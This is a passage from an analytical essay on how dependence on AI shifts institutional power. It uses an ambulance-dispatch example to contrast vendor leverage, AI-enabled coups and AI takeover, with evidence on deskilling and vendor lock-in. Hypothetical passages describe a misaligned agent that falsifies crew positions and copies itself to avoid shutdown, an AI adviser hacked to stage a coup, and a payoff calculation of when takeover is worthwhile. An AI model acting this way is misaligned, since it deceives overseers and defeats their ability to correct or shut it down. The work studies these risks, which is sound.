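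In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey are even more pessimistic about the rule of law, universities and the press. They argue that AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people from one another, and they call current systems a death sentence for civic institutions. That seems too strong as a general rule. In its sixth year, the ambulance agency reaches patients faster than ever, though it can no longer work any other way.

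The oil states are the best historical evidence in Kulveit and colleagues' account. They suggest that rulers pay less attention to people they don't need, but not that the rulers lose control as well, which is the other half of the account.

### Whether everyone loses power or only most people

The main criticism starts from this gap. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. It finds the argument convincing only if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend, or if power ends up with a small number of people.

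The critic argues that if human work loses its value, wages disappear, but income from capital still goes to its owners, who are people. Even if AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them. Owners would still decide what to buy, so AI-made culture would have to please them. The leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies would also keep their formal positions, and their AI systems, if truthful, would warn them that they were about to lose control. The critic can't see why a few dozen well-advised people would let that happen, and guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

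In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, another reader similarly argued that companies still work for their shareholders' benefit, even though most shareholders have little idea what the companies are doing. The reader asked for one concrete story in which shareholders, dictators and corrupt politicians all lose out. One of the paper's authors was sympathetic and replied that the assumption likely to fail first was the one about AI rights. If the law let AI systems own property, income would no longer flow only to people.

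The critic's attempt at such a story was more convincing than expected. It has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular customers. People who tolerate AI systems that sometimes pursue worthless aims of their own get ahead of people who don't, and then adopt beliefs that justify the bargain. They stop wanting advisers who tell them what they are losing, and companies sell them flattering ones. People who insist on truthful AI use less of it and become a shrinking minority. People could find out what is happening, but most prefer not to. A commenter on LessWrong described the problem as a law of conservation of wisdom, meaning that an AI that only satisfies unwise wishes won't make anyone wiser.

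Handing decisions to AI may not be bad at all. People are selfish and often incompetent, and a well-aligned system might serve them better than they serve themselves. Patients who get an ambulance in eight minutes have no obvious reason to care who could have overruled the dispatch. The ability to intervene matters little while the system does what people want, but it matters a great deal once the system fails or people want something else.

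The philosopher Petr Jedlička raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that the argument leaves out resistance. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, feedback between the economy, culture and the state only speeds up the loss of influence, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise, fight over the technology and sometimes reverse a trend, perhaps before the most powerful AI arrives. If several villagers died after a change in the dispatch settings, their families might well campaign until the ministry reopened a control room.

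Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes and protests, but mainly to argue that AI would make them less effective. Jedlička's historical comparisons are illustrations and don't show that resistance would succeed. His objection makes an unopposed decline less believable, but it leaves open who would be in charge after the conflict.

### Counting who can decide

Arguments like these are hard to settle partly because nobody has measured how much control people have lost. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make it measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.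 Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

Suppose the ambulance agency has a board of five people and needs three votes to approve a plan. Sixteen coalitions are decisive: the ten groups of three, which are the minimal ones, the five groups of four, and the whole board. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI can reduce people's influence, and two of them change these numbers directly. The agency might automate two members' work and abolish their seats, or give those seats to AI systems.

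| Board | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions made up only of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Three people, two seats abolished | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 |

With two AI members, the three people can still decide anything if they all agree. If they disagree, the AI systems' votes matter, and if the two systems always vote together, one person's vote is enough to give them a majority.

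The third way is agenda control, in which people cast all the votes but AI chooses what they vote on. Suppose the board has money for one project, and an AI system picks two of the four possible projects for it to compare. If the members saw all four, they would rank them as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | New ambulances | Reopened control room | Higher pay for crews | Storm depot |
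| Two members | Higher pay for crews | Reopened control room | Storm depot | New ambulances |
| One member | Storm depot | Reopened control room | New ambulances | Higher pay for crews |

The control room is everyone's second choice, and it would beat each of the other projects in a two-way vote. Among the other three, ambulances would beat pay by three votes to two, pay would beat the depot by four to one, and the depot would beat ambulances by three to two. Whoever chooses which two projects go on the shortlist can therefore get any of the four, without casting a vote or changing anyone's mind.

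An observer who looked only at the board would miss the shortlisting system's influence. Five people voted freely, any three could carry a motion, and nobody overruled anyone. The observer would have to count the system as a participant, because three members can't approve a project they never see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the research, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes. People don't know about the options the AI has excluded, so they can't ask for them.

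The shortlist is this powerful only because the members disagree. If all five ranked higher pay last, no pair of proposals could make it win, although the system could still keep their favourite off the list. The board could also protect itself by asking staff to suggest one option without using the system, if the staff still know enough to think of a good one.

Now suppose the system scores projects by the minutes they would save over the next year for the money spent. A reopened control room saves no minutes while the system is running, so it always comes last. The vendor chose this measure years ago to compare ambulance purchases, when nobody was thinking about control rooms. So the one project that would make the agency less dependent never reaches the board, even though nobody decided to withhold it. This is probably the clearest way an institution could lose control without anyone gaining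 it.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. In the interview, Boudreaux describes this as the AIs being in control. He gives three reasons why people might not recover from it: the AIs would have to agree to hand power back, people might lack the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complex. But the formal definition would fit three executives at an AI company just as well. The number of minimal coalitions measures how concentrated power is, but we would have to know who their members are to tell whether AI systems or a few people hold that power.

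RAND is developing audits to examine how adopting a new model affects human decision-making in an organisation. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override the AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Override rates will be hard to interpret. If dispatchers reject one recommendation in ten in the first year and one in a hundred in the sixth, the system may have improved or the dispatchers may have stopped checking. Their agency could find out which by including a few deliberately bad recommendations in a training exercise and counting how many the dispatchers catch.

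### The people who still own and update the system

The obvious objection is that somebody owns the system and can change it. The agency's settings team could set it to count savings over twenty years instead of one, and the control room might be on the board's list by the afternoon. The team has that power even if nobody has noticed it. If an audit revealed the effects of the one-year measure, the people able to change it would have the influence from then on, so control would be missing only until they noticed.

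One reply is that changing a system is easier than controlling it, since Chin and colleagues define control as reliably getting the result one wants. A vendor can change how the dispatch system weighs long waits, but it may have no idea what will happen once twenty hospitals' AI systems adjust their bed lists to the new pattern of arrivals. And if its engineers rely on AI to propose and test updates, they are choosing from a shortlist, as the board is.

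This reply works best for large effects that involve many systems. It doesn't apply to the vendor's simplest powers, such as suspending one customer or demanding its call records, because the vendor doesn't need to predict how a whole health service will respond to use them.

Owners may also know exactly what they want to change but be unable to change it without losing out to competitors. Suppose two vendors decide every year whether to have people check each update before release. If both do, each earns 3. If only one does, it falls behind and earns nothing, while its rival earns 5. If neither does, each earns 1. In any single year, each vendor earns more by dropping the checks, whatever the other does, so both drop them and earn 1, although both would earn 3 if they kept them.

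The critic in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* expects companies and governments to escape this trap, because they will face each other again and again. Each vendor can warn that if the other ever drops the checks, it will drop them too, for good. Let *d* be how much a vendor values next year's earnings compared with this year's. Keeping the checks is then worthwhile if

3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*)

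which holds whenever *d* is at least 0.5. Most companies value next year's earnings at much more than half of this year's, so cooperation looks easy.

But the calculation holds only if each vendor can see whether the other is still checking its updates, and if a vendor that falls a year behind survives to retaliate. If a year's lead is enough to win every customer permanently, the losing vendor would have no later chance to retaliate, so its warning would deter nobody. Monitoring would also be much harder among twenty companies in several rival countries than between two. The critic assumes that there will be few important players and that AI will help them coordinate. The disagreement therefore depends partly on facts about the industry that nobody yet knows, such as how long a lead lasts.

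Kulveit and colleagues add a historical argument from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocrats had most of the advantages at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs, so owning valuable assets doesn't guarantee influence when the economy is changing fast. This gives reason to doubt that today's AI companies will stay in charge. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example doesn't show that humans could lose power altogether.

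A better test would be whether an owner could slow down its own system. Suppose the dispatch vendor's managers decided to release updates only twice a year, so that people could check them properly. If they kept their customers, they would clearly have had control. If half the customers left for a faster rival and the managers abandoned the schedule within months, owning the system would have given them very little control over how it developed.

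## How this differs from a takeover by the AI

Suppose the director of the ambulance agency orders the system to send more crews to the villages, and a month later nothing has changed. Three quite different things could explain this, though she might conclude that the AI has taken over.

The vendor may be responsible. The vendor has told her that it will make the change once the ministry drops its inspection rule, and she has accepted the delay because she can't do without the system. Her dependence gives the vendor power, though nobody has broken a law and the software works as its manual describes.

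Control of the ambulance system could also be part of an AI-enabled coup, although it isn't enough to overthrow a government by itself. For example, a president who lost an election might fill the settings team with loyalists and have crews stay in the capital for the night he refuses to leave office. The system would then keep ambulances away from the protesters. In the agency's first year, some dispatchers would have sent crews anyway.

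In an AI takeover, the system itself would be resisting the director. In this version of the example, the vendor has rebuilt it around a general-purpose AI agent, and training has unintentionally given the agent the aim of keeping recorded response times low for as long as possible. Moving crews to the villages would raise the average, and engineers who noticed the problem would retrain the agent. So it shows the director false crew positions and copies itself onto hospital servers in case someone shuts it down. This example involves only one agency, whereas people who warn of a takeover usually mean that humanity as a whole loses control.

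| Question | Power through dependence | AI-enabled coup | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | The controller, such as the vendor, the host or a government | A small group, or one person | One or more AI systems |
| What must the system want or do? | It needs no aims of its own, only to do useful work and be hard to replace | Obey the group, openly or secretly, or give it abilities that others lack | Pursue unintended aims, make plans and recognise that power would help |
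| Did the institution consent? | To the lease and each later step, though perhaps not to the result | No, though it may have agreed to install the system | No, though it may have agreed to install the system |
| Is there a visible moment of seizure? | No | Usually, unless a leader removes legal checks one by one | Perhaps only once resistance would fail |
| What would end it? | A workable alternative, or legal limits on the controller | Removing the group and its control over the system | Disabling every copy and recovering whatever the system controls |

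Consent is the hardest of these to judge. The agency signed the lease and closed its own control rooms, but nobody asked it whether the vendor should influence inspection law. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) describes a similar problem from the Covid-19 pandemic. Contact-tracing apps could work properly on Android phones and iPhones only if they used a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed. The protocol wasn't AI, and it worked as intended. The companies had chosen a design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. Lazar, a philosopher, argues that even if they struck the right balance, the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

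### Why an obedient system still gives someone power

Power through dependence doesn't require a system with superhuman ability either. If human dispatchers in a neighbouring country got crews to patients in seven minutes and the agency's system took eight, the system would be worse than people at the job. The agency would still be just as dependent on it, because the system only has to be better than what the agency could do without it. The system also doesn't have to deceive anyone. The vendor could publish the system's code and every setting, and the director would still have no staff to run a control room.

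Much AI safety research aims to make systems do what people ask. Success would help prevent a takeover by the AI, but it wouldn't settle whose instructions the system should follow when people disagree. If the system carries out every order from whoever has the administrator's password, its obedience gives that person more power. Like the officials in Weber's occupied country, it will work for whoever is in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly observe that AI can shift power between people while behaving exactly as its operators intend.

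A developer could instead train the system to follow the law and refuse improper orders. This would make a coup harder, but the vendor of a leased system would probably decide which orders it refuses. The director would have protection against a president's illegal order but a new reason to worry about the vendor's policies. Refusals also make some people worry about a takeover by the AI, because a system that can reject orders for good reasons might also reject them for bad ones. A measure against one of the three outcomes can therefore make another more likely.

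### The conditions for an AI takeover

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a standard statement of the argument that AI might take control. It concerns systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
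- **Strategic awareness.** Those models are good enough to predict what they would gain from having more power over people.

The argument has six steps. First, by 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. Second, there are strong incentives to build them. Third, it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive enough to use. Fourth, some deployed systems seek power on a large scale, doing perhaps a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Fifth, this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

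Carlsmith gave the first three steps probabilities of 65, 80 and 40 per cent, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened. The probability of all three is therefore about 21 per cent. Including the other three steps lowered the total to about 5 per cent, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10 per cent in 2022. The estimates are personal judgments, and Carlsmith calls them highly unstable.

The original dispatch system would probably lack two of the three properties. It models only roads, crews and hospital beds, so it can't predict what would happen if somebody tried to switch it off, and being good at dispatch gives it little power elsewhere. Carlsmith counts self-driving cars as planners but doubts that they have strategic awareness for a similar reason, because their models cover little beyond maps and nearby traffic. An agent built on a general-purpose model is different. In a 2025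 essay, Carlsmith judged that existing AI agents already met many of the conditions on planning and motivation, though it was less clear whether seeking power would make sense for them.

Researchers disagree about whether capable AI systems would tend to seek power. The usual argument that they would is that money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, and some researchers have tried to prove versions of this mathematically. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges two of the best-known attempts. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more narrowly that such results describe the best possible strategies in particular models and don't establish that a trained system would follow them. These objections weaken the case for a takeover by the AI, but not the case that dependence on a system gives power to whoever controls it, because that doesn't require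 the system to seek anything.

Carlsmith concentrates on systems that seek power because he expects other failures to be easier to contain. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to stay where it is. Similarly, a faulty dispatch system may cost lives, but it won't resist repair. However, if the repair means turning the system off for a week, a director who depends on it may refuse to allow the work.

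### The three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse to cooperate, so a coup leader has to win over enough of them. The report examines AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and argues that it could remove this need. It identifies three risk factors:

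- **Singular loyalty.** An institution replaces its staff with AI systems that openly obey one leader, such as a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone builds systems that appear to serve an institution but covertly serve that person. A company's systems could pass the loyalty on to the next generation they help to build, until an army buys one.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have far better AI for planning, hacking or designing weapons than everyone else, so nobody can keep them in check.

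Forethought says the risk exists whether or not researchers learn to align AI with human goals. If they succeed, someone could align a system with one person's goals. If they fail without noticing, a coup leader might take power using a system that later seizes it for itself.

Dependence is different from exclusive access, though the two are easy to confuse. The agency depends on the dispatch vendor's product, but nobody has exclusive access to it, because the vendor sells it in forty countries. A general with a secret hacking system does have exclusive access, and can use the system against institutions that don't rely on it.

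One of the report's fictional scenarios combines dependence with a coup. An army relies on AI strategic advisers from several companies, but most personnel use the same one because it is better than the rest. A group of officers hacks this adviser and uses it to tell everyone at once that a coup has the army's support and has already succeeded. Nobody resists, because each officer believes that the others have accepted it. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several providers, but this army had already done so. Having several providers would have protected it only if its officers had kept consulting more than one adviser, including ones they thought inferior.

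### How dependence makes a seizure easier

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that institutions' growing reliance on AI decision-makers could become catastrophic if the systems are misaligned. As one remedy, it suggests that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as antitrust authorities act against companies. But an agency can do this only if the institution has another way to make the decisions.

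Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the right to switch a system off is of little use without an alternative to it.

Suppose the director suspects that somebody, or the system itself, is about to misuse the agency's software. A seizure would do 100 units of harm. Shutting the system down would prevent it, but would do 1 unit of harm in the first year and 11 in the sixth, in line with the minutes that patients would lose. She should shut it down if the probability of a seizure, multiplied by 100, is greater than the harm from the shutdown. The probability must therefore be above 1 per cent in the first year, above 11 per cent in the sixth, and above 55 per cent in a sixth-year storm that makes the outage five times as harmful. Anyone planning a seizure can leave much more evidence in the sixth year before a sensible director would act, and has a reason to wait for a storm.

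Dependence might also affect whether a system tries to seize power at all. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith compares a system's best option for seizing power with its best option for continuing to cooperate. The comparison depends on how much the system values success, how bad failure would be, how likely it is to succeed, and how reluctant it is to take the steps along the way. Ignoring reluctance, suppose the system values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. An attempt is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent. That chance might be 10 per cent while the agency can easily switch the system off, but 70 per cent if everyone knows that the agency will hesitate. The agency's hesitation would therefore give the system a reason to attempt a takeover, even though its aims had not changed.

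Human plotters may reason similarly. Forethought expects that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they happened to be in a position to succeed. A staffed control room would make an attempt less attractive both to them and to a misaligned system, and no one would have to inspect the software or guess who is disloyal.

A second copy of the dispatch software would not have the same effect, because if the original is secretly loyal to the president, the copy is too. Sienicki and Sienicki note that extra copies can also make a dangerous process harder to stop, since engineers have to find and disable them all.

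### What a seizure would still need

Reluctance to shut a system down doesn't put anyone in power. Even a vendor that bargained perfectly could get no more than the agency would lose by dropping the system. If the vendor demanded control of the government, the country would drop the system and go back to waiting nineteen minutes for an ambulance. The vendor could get much more if it also ran the country's payments, power grid and army, which is closer to the situation that Stead and Hobbs fear.

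A coup leader also needs force, or at least needs others to believe that resistance is hopeless. Forethought describes four ways to get force through AI: a command structure that lets one person direct military systems, secret loyalties built into those systems, hacking, and secretly building new weapons. The leader wouldn't need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. But the dispatch vendor has no battalions, and its hold over the agency does little to help it get any. After seizing power, a coup leader must also keep it once courts, officials and other countries have had time to respond.

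A misaligned system would have to do even more. Carlsmith stresses that a system that seeks power may not get it. The system might need to hide from people monitoring it, break into well-defended computers, and obtain money and processing power. For work in the physical world, it would need robots or people willing to help, and large factories are hard to conceal. Even if it were better than any individual expert, it might still lose to an organisation of experts with trustworthy AI of their own. Dependence could remove some of these obstacles in advance. Carlsmith notes that an AI could control automated infrastructure more easily than infrastructure that needs human workers, so the system would need less human help at an agency that had already automated its control rooms.

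Finally, the seizure would have to last. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of restoring their influence, so dependence, or even a temporary loss of control, isn't enough. The agency's retired dispatchers could train successors in a year or two, even if the service ran badly in the meantime. Anyone claiming that a whole society could never recover would have to explain why nobody could do something equivalent.

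### Whether an AI system can hold power itself

So far, the dispatch system has held power only in the takeover example, where it has aims of its own. Some writers think a system can hold power without such a takeover.

Lazar treats power as a relation between agents, in which one can substantially affect another's interests, options or beliefs. On this view, something very likely has power over you if it can affect you substantially, could have acted differently, and is not under another agent's effective control. When a program only applies rules that people wrote, those people have the power, but a system may have power itself if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works too fast and on too large a scale for its designers to control. Lazar considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases", and thinks growing reliance on such systems extends power to more of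 people's choices and concentrates it in fewer hands.

The chatbot example shows that whether a system passes Lazar's test depends on what counts as effective control. OpenAI doesn't choose each of ChatGPT's replies, but it can retrain the model or withdraw it. The dispatch system is in a similar position. It settles most individual dispatches on its own, so at that level it seems to pass the test. But the settings team decides whether villages wait longer than cities, so the team has the power at the level of policy. A claim about who has power therefore needs to specify the level, as Chin and colleagues point out about control.

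Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and count some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. They count a system as an actor if others have to organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and can't easily bypass or override it. They compare this with the way courts and governments came to treat companies as actors without believing that companies had minds. They say nothing about whether AI is conscious, and they exclude markets, which produce results without an identifiable decision-maker.

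Under this definition, dependence can turn a tool into an actor. In the agency's first year, staff could bypass the dispatch system with a map and a telephone. By the sixth year they no longer could, so the system had become an actor, even if its software had not changed. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues include being hard to remove among the qualities that make a system an actor, along with opacity, built-in values, and the use of information from many people.

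The comparison with companies is weak in one important respect. A company has managers who can make demands, accept a compromise or go to court. Power in Emerson's sense means getting something despite resistance, and the dispatch system wants nothing from the agency. Calling it an actor may also help the people who chose its settings avoid blame. The label does draw attention to effects that nobody chose, such as the shortlist that always leaves out the control room, but the vendor can still obtain every concession that the agency's dependence on the system makes possible.

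The disagreement would matter much less for the rebuilt agent that copies itself onto hospital servers. Its designers no longer control it and the agency can't bypass it, so it would hold power on Lazar's account and count as an actor on the other account.

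## Whether an institution can go back to working without the system

The agency could take back most of the power from whoever controls the dispatch system by showing that it can manage without the system. If it can, people who think that being indispensable is not power are right about this vendor. If crews would need nineteen minutes without the system, and would still need them years later, the view that dependence gives the controller power passes its first test. The agency could recover by having its own staff do the work again or by moving to another supplier. There is some evidence about staff from medical studies, and rather more about suppliers from public contracts.

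### Whether staff lose the skill

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

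Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The physician Robert Wachter told Scientific American that even highly skilled professionals might get worse at their work as they come to depend on AI.

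This was an observational study, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, against 795 in the first, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. The study also covered only one AI product and had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

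The result is harder to interpret because, with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that using AI had weakened the doctors' unaided work, and that earlier trials therefore exaggerated AI's benefits. But if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, detection would also have fallen both with and without the AI, so some of the six-point fall may not reflect a loss of skill.

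A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who stopped using software that detects polyps. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (June 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

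| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers could not detect a difference between either group's starting and final results. Three of the experienced doctors had got worse and three had got better.

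The trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything between a fall to roughly 23 per cent and a rise to roughly 31 per cent. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which could hide a decline. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

Both studies may be right, because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may wear off once the AI is gone. If so, the ambulance agency would do worse on the first night of an outage than in the third month. The Norwegian averages cover the whole final phase, so they would not show a dip in the first few days.

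Other evidence is thin. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady and the best detectors improved faster, though three years of ordinary practice might account for that. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills last better than others. In a 2014 experiment, Stephen Casner and colleagues put sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and reduced the automation. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and working out what to do next. Dispatching ambulances seems closer to those tasks than to flying by hand.

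All of these people were still doing their jobs, whereas the ambulance agency's older dispatchers have retired. Suppose the agency once had 40 dispatchers who could each handle ten calls an hour. If all of them stayed but lost a fifth of their ability, roughly the relative fall in the Polish study, they could still handle 320 calls an hour. If 30 retired and the other ten kept their full ability, they could handle 100. An institution that wants to keep its fallback should probably worry more about losing trained staff than about the remaining staff forgetting their skills.

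### Horizon and the British Post Office

The other option is to switch to a new supplier. Few institutions have tried to leave an AI decision system after relying on it for years, so the best evidence comes from other software that institutions could not easily do without.

The British Post Office still uses Horizon, its accounting and sales system, although it says it wants to leave the supplier, Fujitsu. Few customers have had a stronger reason to leave. The Post Office signed the contract in July 1999. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing from branch accounts, and more than 900 of the sub-postmasters who ran the branches were wrongfully prosecuted. Sub-postmasters won a court case over Horizon in 2019.

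| Attempt to leave | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Move Horizon to Amazon's cloud | Abandoned in November 2022 | £31 million to abandon |
| Build a replacement in-house | Dropped after a new plan in November 2024 | Budget rose from £180 million to £1.1 billion |
| Hire a new operator and buy a new sales system | Suppliers signed by August 2026, with no dates yet for branches | Estimated at £410 million |

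The first row comes from the BBC's *Post Office paid Fujitsu £95m to extend Horizon*. Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued* revealed the budget in the second row and a government review that rated the project "currently unachievable". The estimate in the third row comes from TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*.

Each failure meant more payments to Fujitsu. Extensions up to April 2025 cost £95.6 million, and the Post Office then needed another year because its own replacement was late. In November 2025 it agreed to pay £41 million for the year to March 2027. The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), the official notice of that deal, warns that a further six to twelve months may be necessary. It puts the contract's total value at £2.479 billion, up from an original value of about £847 million.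 Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reports that Fujitsu may not leave until 2028 and that a full replacement might take until 2033.

The Post Office gives mostly technical reasons for staying with Horizon. It says the system combines banking, financial services, government services, mail and retail in one old program written in outdated languages, and that no product on the market could do all of this without extensive development. It also says a hurried change would disrupt branches, complicate the transfer of data and risk losing know-how. A public body has to give reasons like these to extend a contract without competition, so it has some incentive to exaggerate, but two failed attempts to leave suggest that the difficulty is real.

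The price does not suggest that Fujitsu has exploited its position. The latest extension costs less than half the contract's average of about £90 million a year, although the services have changed since 1999. The BBC's later report, *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*, quotes a government spokesperson who blamed "past under-investment". The Post Office could not leave Fujitsu because it had spent too little on an alternative, so Fujitsu did not have to do anything to keep the contract.

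Leaving Fujitsu will not end the dependence either. According to the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, the consultancy Accenture will take over running Horizon day to day and build the back end of its successor. The Post Office has already awarded Accenture some related work without competition, saying that no other company could do it while safely keeping the existing services going.

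### French intelligence and a US Navy command

France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, has used Palantir's data-analysis software since 2016. It chose Palantir after the 2015 terrorist attacks, when no French product was ready. In December 2025 it renewed the contract for three years (Malay Mail, 2025). Six months later, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the service would replace Palantir with ArgonOS, a platform from the French company ChapsVision.

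Lecornu's office said that Palantir's tools would stay in use until the service had integrated ArgonOS, which should take one to three years, according to the military news site SOFX. The office called the December renewal a "temporary solution" until a French product was ready. Palantir replied that its contract remained "fully in force", NDTV reported.

Press reports estimate how long this change will take, but not what it will cost in euros. ChapsVision came through a partnership that French intelligence, customs and police services set up in 2022. If the estimate is right, France will have needed five to seven years from that partnership to get a working replacement. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Validée sur le papier, pas encore sur le terrain* ("approved on paper, not yet in the field"), also expects a long transition. The government seems committed, since Journal du Net's *ChapsVision* (2026)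 reports that the platform will equip much of the French administration as well. But it is not yet clear that the product can match the one analysts have used for a decade.

The Naval Sea Systems Command, which builds and maintains US Navy ships, has not yet chosen a replacement for Microsoft's cloud. In 2021 a small company won a competition to supply the command with cloud services that ran on Microsoft's cloud. When that contract had problems, the command gave Microsoft a three-year contract without competition. According to the official justification, quoted in Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025), the command's systems "would be unable to provide critical mission capabilities" without these services, and the government would have to re-engineer everything "from the ground up" to use another provider.

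The command withheld the contract's price and gave no figure for the rebuild. In April 2025 it asked Amazon, Google and Oracle whether they could take over, and all three said they could not support the full requirement as it stood or meet the deadline. Because the command had built its systems with tools specific to Microsoft's cloud, it had only one possible supplier four years after an open competition.

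### Exits that worked

The Pentagon's Project Maven changed its main supplier within about two years of starting, at a time the Pentagon did not choose. Google withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Toh and Mullins recount that Palantir quickly took over the contract, and Maven became far more important than it had been under Google. However, Maven was only a year old when Google withdrew, and commanders did not yet run wars with it. The military was in the same position as the ambulance agency in its first year, when the old way of working still existed.

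Amazon left Oracle after depending on it for much longer. Its consumer business had stored its records in Oracle databases, and in October 2019 Amazon announced that it had switched off the last one, apart from some used by other companies' software. More than 100 teams had moved 75 petabytes of data out of nearly 7,500 databases, and Amazon said that its database costs had fallen by over 60 per cent. Amazon sells rival databases, so it had a commercial interest in publicising the move. Unlike the Post Office, it also had thousands of engineers who understood both the old product and the new one.

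These exits suggest the age of the system matters less than who understands it. Toh and Mullins argue that from the late 1970s the US government outsourced more and more of its technology and gave up its ability to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. They want it to rebuild some of that expertise and accept the upfront cost. The ambulance agency could do the same on a small scale by employing a few engineers who know how the dispatch system connects to the hospitals, even if they never write a replacement.

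### How notice and exit time affect the vendor's leverage

A slow exit is much less dangerous if the old supplier has to keep working until it is finished. In the earlier bargaining example, falling back on the decayed fallback cost the agency 60. Suppose that this is the cost of each year without a proper replacement. If finding and installing a replacement takes *T* years, and the vendor must keep serving the agency for *N* years after giving notice, the agency loses

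60 × (*T* − *N*)

whenever *T* is longer than *N*, and nothing otherwise.

| Time to replace the system | Notice the vendor must give | Agency's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 days | 175 |
| 3 years | 1 year | 120 |
| 1 year | 30 days | 55 |
| 1 year | 1 year | 0 |

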